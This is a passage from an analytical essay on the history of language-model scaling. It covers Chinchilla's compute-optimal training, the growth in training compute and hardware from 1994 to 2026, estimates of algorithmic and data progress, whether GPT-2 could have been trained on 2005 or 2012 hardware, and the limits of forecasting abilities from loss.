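Here E is the unpredictability of the text itself, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little training text. They also estimated the best allocation in two other ways. In one, they fixed the compute, varied the model size and looked for the lowest loss. The three methods gave exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 for the growth of model size with compute, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals. One published interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, does look far too narrow for a fit to about 400 runs.

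The most convincing evidence was a direct comparison of two models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also cost less to run because it needed a quarter of the arithmetic for each token. However, this was the only comparison they had at full scale.

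The usual summary of their result is about 20 training tokens per weight. GPT-3 had 1.7. By this rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per weight, because the rule minimises only the cost of training, and a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

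### The decision to spend

A laboratory planning a very large training run usually knows its budget in advance and can afford only one attempt. In 2003, the Montreal group had no formula to predict how much three more weeks of training on 40 processors would improve its model. A scaling law let a developer estimate the result from much smaller runs. The seven smaller models that Brown and colleagues trained had 25 billion weights in total, so together they took about 14% of the compute used for GPT-3.

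In 2020 the case for larger models was still in dispute. Brown and colleagues cite an argument from that year that enlarging hardware and data was the wrong approach, because doubling the size of a recent model had improved its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%. They replied that GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 8 percentage points even with no examples in its prompt, and that the smooth trend in loss was a reason to expect such gains. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen wrote that he had expected the loss curve to bend by about 100 billion weights and changed his mind when it did not. He argued that a run 100 times larger would be affordable, but doubted that many organisations would try it.

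The estimate covered only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that nobody could have guessed the range of GPT-3's writing from its score on the Penn Treebank.

An error in the scaling law could also waste a lot of money. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion weights but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, in line with the practice of using extra compute to make models larger. Its training took almost 50% more compute than that of Chinchilla, which later scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests used for both models.

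## How much was hardware, how much money and how much method

Between 1994 and 2024, the training compute of documented language models grew by a factor of at least three trillion. Faster chips and larger budgets both contributed. Better training methods and text also reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of the reduction range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold per year.

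### Training compute from 1994 to 2026

Most of the figures below are estimates. We calculated ours either from a network's size and the amount of text it was trained on or from its hardware and training time. Epoch AI estimated the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. That estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

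| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Schmidhuber and Heil's text compressor | 3 × 10¹² to 1.3 × 10¹³ | Our estimate |
| 2003 | Montreal network, AP News | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | Our estimate |
| 2011 | Sutskever and colleagues' character network | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Our rough estimate |
| 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues' large LSTM | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | Our estimate |
| 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues' best LSTM | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Our estimate |
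| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Our rough estimate (length of training not published) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | Our estimate, matches the published figure |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | Our estimate |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's figure |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI estimate |
| 2026 | Reflection AI's Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Our estimate |

We found no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the largest recent runs may well have used more than any in the table.

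Training compute roughly doubled every year between the AP News run and the best LSTM of 2016, then grew more than fivefold per year until Llama 3.1.

### Dividing up a factor of nine billion

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, took about nine billion times as much training compute as the AP News network. Both papers describe their hardware well enough to divide this growth into three factors:

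training compute = processors × FLOP/s achieved per processor × seconds

The LSTM of 2016 is a useful intermediate point.

| | AP News, 2003 | Best LSTM, 2016 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Growth 2003–2016 | Growth 2016–2024 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 40 | 32 | 16,384 | 0.8 | 512 | 410 |
| FLOP/s per processor | 58 million | 850 billion | 400 trillion | 15,000 | 470 | 6.9 million |
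| Days | 21 | 21 | 67 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Training compute | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 770,000 | 9 billion |

(The 67 days for Llama assume that all the chips ran without interruption.)

Speed per processor accounts for 69% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same. The number of processors accounts for 26% and the length of the run for 5%. Until 2016, all of the growth came from speed. From 2016 to 2024, extra processors and longer training together contributed a factor of about 1,600, compared with 470 from speed.

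A data-centre chip costs far more than an ordinary PC's processor, so higher speed per processor does not always make computation cheaper. If each of Meta's chips, with its share of the server and network, cost 40 times as much as one of the Montreal group's processors, Meta used hardware costing about 16,000 times as much for 3.2 times as long. Spending would then explain a factor of about 52,000, and hardware efficiency, the amount of computation per dollar, would explain the remaining factor of about 170,000. The two would have contributed almost equally. The price ratio of 40 is an assumption, but with any ratio from 10 to 100, hardware efficiency accounts for between about half and three fifths of the growth.

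Some of the increase in speed also came from better methods. The Montreal group's processors completed about one operation every 20 clock cycles. If we take one operation per cycle as their full capacity, they ran at 5% utilisation, compared with about 40% for Meta's chips. Much of this eightfold difference came from training on many tokens at once. Meta's chips also used shorter, less precise numbers, so each operation took less work.

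### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute models from different years need to reach the same performance. If a model from 2020 needed 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain perplexity and a model from 2022 needed 10²⁰, the requirement halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

Few pairs of models match this neatly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to many models at once. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let the value of each weight and each training token grow over time:

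loss = A ÷ (N × e^(a × years))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × years))^β

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. The growth rates a and b measure how much faster performance improved than size and data alone would predict. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two. If better methods doubled the effective number of weights and the effective amount of text every 16 months each, they would double effective compute every eight months.

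The data covered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia text. Only about 231 had all the necessary information, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues kept at most three from each paper. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by fitting each one with one model left out and then predicting that model's result. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Combining different versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The paper's headline result is about eight months, with an interval of 2 to 22 that is labelled 90% in one place and 95% in another.

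At 7.5 months per halving, progress from 2014 to 2023 comes to a factor of about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. When they compared models that matched the performance of two earlier models, they got longer halving times of about 12 and 17 months, equivalent to 2-fold and 1.6-fold reductions per year.

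Researchers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges that this is false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

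### Faster estimates for recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced perplexity with scores on 38 tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. k can be estimated by comparing models trained in the same way but at different sizes. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year. To get one year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

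This figure depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4 per year, Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The estimate of six is very uncertain because the slope is based on only 12 models.

MIRI used a simpler method for models from 2023 to 2025. It took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to the fall in compute over time. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60-fold.

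Individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold per year, because one unusual model can change a line greatly. The line for a score of 45 began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, so the line overstated the rate of progress. In response to a critic, MIRI's author repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

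One example from the post supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. By contrast, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of training compute, and found an improvement equivalent to 2- to 5-fold per year.

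MIRI's estimate differs from the earlier ones in large part because it measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability. Once a company has built a capable model, others can use its answers as training text for a smaller one, a method called distillation. The smaller model's compute total does not include the compute used for the larger one. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's text network BERT, kept 97% of the original's capability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. MIRI includes them because future developers will also have existing models to learn from, but this means its figures probably overstate how quickly better methods advance the best models.

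Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI's scores also include improvements from later training. Recent models can also reason at length before answering, and MIRI did not count the extra compute this takes for every question. Developers may also have trained recent models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of 6 to 8 months and argues that they measure different things. One measures the cost of using models, not training them.

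### Better text

None of these methods fully separates better algorithms from better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explains most of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an openly documented model. The oldest collection was a copy of GPT-2's training text, and the newest used a trained classifier to select useful web pages.

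At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed for the same test scores by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 per year, much less than the usual estimate of three. Small models may benefit more from carefully selected text because they have less room for useless material, so the advantage of data over recipes could be smaller in the largest models. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and some of the newer text had been selected in ways that suited the tests.

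### Gains that depend on scale

An improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same share of compute in every run. One that halves the compute needed would save 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in a run that would otherwise take 10¹⁶, and 5 × 10²¹ in one that would otherwise take 10²². A scale-dependent improvement saves a larger share in larger runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern transformer, removing or replacing one component at a time, such as its optimiser, its activation function or its way of representing word order. Most components reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed loss by less than a factor of two.

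The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a direct comparison at about 10¹⁵ FLOP found it only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for better text, better tokens and mixture-of-experts models brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each type:

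transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated unpredictability of the text. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger.

If we set the two losses equal, the compute an LSTM needs is proportional to C^1.39, where C is the transformer's compute and the exponent is 0.093 ÷ 0.067. Dividing by C gives the transformer's advantage, which is proportional to C^0.39 and so becomes about 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in C. An advantage of 7.9 at 10¹⁵ FLOP becomes about 19 at 10¹⁶, close to the 20 that Gundlach and colleagues give for that scale, and about 4,000 at 10²².

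Their own extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 |
| All changes together | 3,360 |

The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' recommendations with Hoffmann and colleagues' gave a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs. Ordinary improvements to the transformer after 2017 contributed little.

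For small runs, better hardware contributed more than better methods, the reverse of the usual comparison. Gundlach and colleagues take 32-fold as a typical hardware improvement over ten years. Over roughly the same length of time, better methods gave a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP about a 20-fold gain.

Scale dependence also changes what an annual rate means. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. If developers kept using the same transformer design and increased training compute at this rate, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% per year without any new invention, while its advantage over another transformer would not grow.

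### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, so the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. The curves fit the measured points very well, but this does not show that the same slope continues at larger scales.

Small changes in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The experiment therefore cannot rule out the factor of 22,000 from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The two central estimates differ by a factor of 6.5, which better text could partly explain.

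The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Its training signal reached back only 32 steps, while the transformer could use its whole context of 128 tokens. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little about training large LSTMs. Better settings could make the LSTM's curve steeper and reduce the transformer's lead.

The two statistical estimates of the transformer's advantage differ even more than the totals do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a factor of 8.4 for a run of 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues later got 352 at nearly the same scale. Ho's group assumed that the transformer reduced loss by a fixed percentage and had the same exponents as other networks, which left little room for its advantage to grow with scale. Gundlach's group allowed different exponents but had to infer them from tiny models.

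The evidence for a large advantage is stronger at intermediate scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a translation experiment that showed a 61-fold gain over an older recurrent design. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. The advantage probably grows with compute, but the factor of 352 is only a rough guide to its size.

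### Why hardware and method overlap

When a method's value depends on scale, its share of the credit for progress depends on the order in which we count the changes. Suppose we start with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP and end with a modern transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²². We credit the method with a factor of 20 if we change it before increasing the compute, and with a factor of 3,360 if we change it afterwards. The second order shifts a factor of 168 from compute to method, but neither order is more correct, because the total gain required both changes.

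Developers also needed computing power to find better methods. The Montreal group had little opportunity to try other settings on AP News, and Hoffmann and colleagues had to train more than 400 models to correct the balance between model size and amount of training text. Without large experiments, it is hard to tell which methods will work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a researcher with a small budget may reject a method whose advantage appears only in larger runs. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

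Other methods made it possible to use more hardware. FlashAttention, for example, calculates attention faster without changing the number of operations, so it does not count as algorithmic progress when researchers measure only FLOP. In the comparison between AP News and Llama, improvements like this appear as higher speed per processor. Patel and Han suggest that better model designs helped mainly by letting developers train on larger machines without the run becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. The transformer's parallel training is one example, so method also accounts for part of the 470-fold increase in speed per processor after 2016.

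## Could it have been done earlier?

By 2005, one computer was fast enough to train GPT-2 in a few months. By 2012, about 160 gaming cards could have done it in three months. Slow hardware therefore explains why nobody trained such a model in the 1990s, but only part of the delay until OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The fastest computer in the world in 2005 was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In a blog post, dynomight estimated that training GPT-2 on it would have taken 41 days, based on about 10²¹ FLOP of training and a speed of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

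That speed comes from Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations. Most of the work is large matrix multiplications, which keep processors unusually busy. TOP500 (2005), which ranks supercomputers by this benchmark, listed a Linpack speed of 281 trillion FLOP/s and a peak of 367 trillion that November.

Scientific programs ran more slowly. NNSA (2006), the agency responsible for the laboratory, announced a record of 207 trillion FLOP/s for Qbox, a materials-science program. SC06 (2006), a supercomputing conference, described Qbox's calculation as a mix of linear algebra, Fourier transforms and other steps. HPC Challenge (2006), a benchmark competition, recorded only 2.3 trillion FLOP/s for a Fourier transform spread across the whole machine, which requires the processors to exchange a lot of data.

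| Assumed speed | Trillion FLOP/s | Days for 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 367 | 32 |
| Linpack | 281 | 41 |
| Qbox | 207 | 56 |
| 30% utilisation | 110 | 105 |
| Fourier transform across the machine | 2.3 | 5,000 |

Epoch AI's default of 30% utilisation for large language models is a better guide than either extreme. A transformer mostly multiplies matrices, so it would have run much faster than the Fourier transform. But the processors would have had to exchange a lot of data, because none had enough memory to hold the whole model.

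*The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) describes a machine with 65,536 nodes, each with two processors and 512 megabytes of memory. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. For each weight, training with a modern optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages. At eight bytes per number, this comes to 48 gigabytes, about 94 times the memory of one node. The whole machine had 32 terabytes, so it had enough memory in total.

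Suppose 256 nodes shared each copy of the model, and the machine trained 256 copies in parallel, each on two texts of 1,024 tokens. The weights, gradients and averages would take up 188 megabytes per node, leaving more than 300 megabytes for intermediate results. Each batch would need 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 17 seconds at the Linpack speed.

The nodes would also have to combine their partial results four times per layer. In total, each node would send about 10 gigabytes per batch. A node had six outgoing links, each with a capacity of 175 megabytes per second, so this would take 10 seconds using all six links or 57 seconds using one. Exchanging gradients between copies would add about half a second. At these rates, training would take between two and six months, a range that includes the 105 days in the table.

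The amount of computation is also uncertain. The four estimates that dynomight considered range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take between 20 and 260 days at 30% utilisation.

Dynomight puts the cost of BlueGene/L at $290 million. If the machine had a useful life of five years, 105 days of use would have cost about $17 million, plus a few hundred thousand dollars for electricity. IBM also had a smaller version at its research centre, which would have taken about 11 months at 30% utilisation. IBM had used statistical language models since at least 1988, when, according to MIT FutureTech, it created a translation system trained on Canadian parliamentary records. So at least one company had both a suitable computer and a reason to be interested.

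The web already had plenty of raw text in 2005, though a reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected the 40 gigabytes used to train GPT-2 that year. That is 25 times as much text as Goodman had used in 2001. In 2006, Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, more than 100 times the amount GPT-2 needed. OpenAI chose GPT-2's text with the help of votes on Reddit, which opened only in 2005. A search company could instead have selected pages by the number of links to them, although the resulting text might have been worse.

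The lack of later methods was a more serious obstacle. Curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models imply that an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would have done only as well as a transformer trained with about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The LSTM would also have been harder to spread over 65,536 nodes, because it has to process words one after another.

A few years earlier, even a researcher with a complete description of GPT-2 could not have trained it in a reasonable time. The fastest computer of 2003, Japan's Earth Simulator, had a peak speed of 41 trillion FLOP/s (TOP500, 2005, June list). At 30% utilisation, it would have needed 2.6 years to train GPT-2. According to TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*, the fastest computer of November 2000 ran at about 4 trillion FLOP/s. It would have needed eight years, even if it had sustained that speed throughout.

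### The largest feasible run in 2012

In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) asked how large a model someone with an unlimited budget could have trained on cards of this type. Their program simulates how the chips in a large cluster divide the work and how long they wait for data from memory and from one another.

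They looked for the largest three-month run in which the cards kept at least 80% of their highest sustainable utilisation. The result was 10²⁶ FLOP, which they describe as enough for a model as big as GPT-4. The run would have needed 16 million cards. At $300 each, these alone would have cost about $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The simulation covers ideal conditions, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess some of the card's specifications, including network delays. It also leaves out whether Nvidia could have made so many cards or anyone could have powered them. Nvidia rated the GTX 580 at 244 watts, so 16 million would have drawn about 3.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

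The result is more useful for smaller models. Training GPT-2 takes 10²¹ FLOP, so 160 cards could have done it in three months. The cards would have cost $48,000, and the computers to hold them might have doubled or tripled that, but a university could still have afforded it. GPT-3 would have needed about 50,000 cards, worth $15 million, which a large company could have afforded.

### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP since 1946

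MIT FutureTech compared the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three years. That is roughly the compute it assumes for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The last column of the table scales these costs down to a run the size of GPT-2's. All costs are in 2026 dollars.

| Year | Machine | Utilisation | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | 100% | $9 × 10²¹ | $9 × 10¹⁶ |
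| 2012 | Titan | 25% | $12 billion | $120,000 |
| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | 40% | $105 million | $1,050 |

ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer built for the US Army, could do about 500 FLOP/s. Running continuously for nine years, it would have completed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP and cost about $724,000 to build and power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 700 trillion ENIACs nine years. Adjusted for inflation, their cost would be about 70 million times the world's current annual output.

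MIT FutureTech says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from 1946 to 2012, but its dollar figures imply a fall of about 700 billion-fold, so the stated number is a thousand times too large. Its figure for 2012 to 2026, a 114-fold fall, is correct.

The error also affects the comparison between hardware efficiency and investment. According to MIT FutureTech, investment in notable models grew 1.5-fold per year until 2012 and 4.3-fold per year afterwards, so hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment in the period up to 2012. With the corrected figure, it grew only 1.7 times as much.

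But these growth rates cannot describe spending. If spending had grown 4.3-fold per year since 2012, a run that costs $105 million today would have cost 14 cents in 2012. The rates look more like growth in training compute. Dividing them by the gains in efficiency suggests that spending hardly changed from 1946 to 2012 and then grew about 6.5 million-fold. MIT FutureTech's main conclusion therefore still holds: more efficient hardware drove the growth before 2012, and larger budgets drove most of it afterwards.

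### Modern methods on old computers

A researcher who had known about transformers in the mid-1990s would have gained little from them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage shrinks as training runs get smaller. If their curves still hold at the scale of Schmidhuber and Heil's text compressor, a transformer would have needed about as much compute as an LSTM. For a run the size of the Montreal group's AP News experiment, it would have been about 14 times as efficient. That gain equals seven or eight years of hardware progress, but the group's 40 processors would still have needed more than 13,000 years to train GPT-2 at the speed they achieved.

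Other methods would have helped more in 2003. In 2014, Zaremba and colleagues used dropout to train a large LSTM that had half the perplexity of networks from 2012 on the same corpus. The Montreal processors could have trained it in 80 days, but a single workstation like Schmidhuber and Heil's would have taken 7 to 42 years.

By 2003, a research group with the right training methods could probably have built a much better neural language model for a small corpus. But someone would still have had to find those methods, and each attempt at this scale would have taken weeks.

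Karpathy (2022) ran a real experiment of this kind, though with images. He rebuilt a 1989 network by LeCun and colleagues that recognised handwritten digits from postcodes. The original had 9,760 weights and took three days to train on 7,291 small images using a Sun workstation. Karpathy repeated the training on his laptop in about 90 seconds. He then added modern methods one at a time and tested each version on 2,007 other images.

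| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax output and a matching error measure | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a modern optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Together, the changes removed about 60% of the errors, but they would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve. Training on 50,000 images left 54 errors with the old methods and 24 with all the new ones.

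After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried an image transformer with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 design, but it did worse. He noted that many later inventions matter only in much larger networks, and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

The result agrees with the estimates for small language models, but it probably exaggerates how much the same knowledge would have helped with text. More than half of the improvement came from shifting the images, and there is no equally simple way to make new sentences from old ones. Karpathy also had to use digits from a later collection because the original data seems to be lost. He checked every change on the test digits, so he may have favoured changes that happened to suit them.

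### Was computing power the limit?

MIT FutureTech argues that inefficient hardware was the main constraint on AI for most of the past 70 years. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1957 and had discussed deeper networks by 1962. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation before it came into general use in the 1980s. With faster computers, researchers could have tested these ideas sooner. Good results would have attracted more people and money and shown which missing ideas were worth looking for. Even the training text depended on cheap hardware, because millions of people needed computers before they could fill the web with writing.

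This argument is convincing for the 1990s but much weaker for the years after 2012, when the computation for GPT-2 would have cost roughly as much as a few graphics workstations or, at Titan's price, $120,000. Some of the missing methods, such as gradient clipping and the LSTM, also needed very little computing power to test on small problems. If we credit faster hardware with every idea that came after it, no delay could count as evidence against the argument.

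### Was it a lack of ideas and attention?

The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested that people simply missed an opportunity. "We could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now," he said, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model*. His evidence was a small language model running on an old PC with 128 megabytes of memory.

The remark seems to refer to an experiment that the AI company EXO Labs described in *Running Llama on Windows 98*. The company bought a Pentium II computer for £118.88 and copied trained models onto it. A model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens per second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one. The company estimated that a model with a billion weights would produce 0.0093 tokens per second, or one every 108 seconds.

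Generating text takes much less computation than training a model to do it. At one token per second, the 15-million-weight model used about 31 million FLOP/s. Training it on 20 tokens per weight would take 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 28 years at that speed. The smallest model would need about five days, but it can do little more than tell very simple stories. Its training text came from a collection written by OpenAI's much larger models, so it was not available in 1998.

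Zaremba and colleagues' LSTM is better evidence for Andreessen's view than the old PC. The Montreal group had enough computing power to train it in 2003 but did not know how. Even so, the model could not have held a conversation, though it would have improved a speech recogniser.

### Did the available hardware hide good ideas?

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. On this view, the amount of computing power matters less than the kind of machine. Ranzato and colleagues used 16,000 processor cores for their 2012 image network, but a year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

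The same selection can work against newer ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to recognize rotated objects more reliably. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for large matrix multiplications. Researchers may therefore reject them before finding out how well they would work at scale.

The language models of this period partly fit Hooker's account. N-gram counting suited computers that could quickly look up stored numbers, and the transformer suits graphics processors better than recurrent networks do. But n-gram models also succeeded because they predicted large corpora almost as well as the first neural models, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The transformer also makes better use of distant text, regardless of the chip's speed. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether an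 idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The ideas that might best support her argument were never tested because nobody had the resources.

### Would anyone have paid for it?

According to dynomight, the main obstacle was that nobody knew the model would be worth building. When the United States decided in 1961 to send people to the moon, engineers knew the physics, and politicians knew what success would look like. In 2000, language modellers did not know how to make their models much better, how long it would take, what it would cost or how good the result might be. Each small success attracted a little more money and a few more people, which made the next success possible.

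A thought experiment separates this obstacle from the others. Suppose civilisation collapses and survivors later rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to train one that writes usefully. According to dynomight, they would probably build such a model earlier than we did, because they could justify a large project before they knew the details.

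The survivors would still have to invent a suitable network, and they could make only three or four full attempts per year on BlueGene/L. They would need to do most of their research on smaller models, where the transformer's advantage is hard to see. Knowing what a successful model could do might persuade them to keep looking, but they would still not know which designs to try.

Researchers also didn't know how much larger models would help, partly because they lacked the computing power to find out. Kaplan and colleagues could predict the benefits of larger models only after training many smaller ones, and in 2003 even a modest series of such experiments would have taken years. But by 2012 a laboratory could have bought enough gaming graphics cards to run a useful series. Uncertainty about the benefits therefore better explains the delay between 2012 and GPT-2's release in 2019 than the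 delay in the 1990s, when even a laboratory certain of success would have had to wait for a faster computer.

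## Forecasting capability jumps from compute

Neural language models were too expensive for decades, then computing became cheaper and they began to work. Some forecasters apply the same reasoning to future AI systems:

1. A method's error falls steadily as training compute grows.
2. Training compute will grow by a known factor by a certain year.
3. With the error expected for that year, models will have a certain ability.
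4. The ability will therefore appear by that year.

The history best supports the claim that error falls steadily. Kaplan and colleagues' power law held for GPT-3, and Williams and colleagues had already measured steady gains from larger recurrent networks. In 2003, however, the Montreal group had trained only one network on AP News, which was too few to fit a trend.

Growth in compute was much harder to foresee. Between 2003 and 2016, the training compute of the runs in this history roughly doubled every year. A forecaster who extended that trend from the best LSTM of 2016 would have expected a run of GPT-3's size in about 2029. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020 because it was willing to spend far more on a single run. Hardware efficiency rose more regularly than spending, so it is easier to forecast, but it explains only part of the growth.

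The least reliable step in forecasting capability from compute is predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-3's loss would not have shown what the model could do.

### From lower error to a new ability

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all the tokens in a text, but an ability may affect the loss on very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, and a larger one gives it 0.99. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by only 0.0023, or about 0.1% of the loss predicted for GPT-3. A model can therefore learn arithmetic with almost no visible change in the loss curve.

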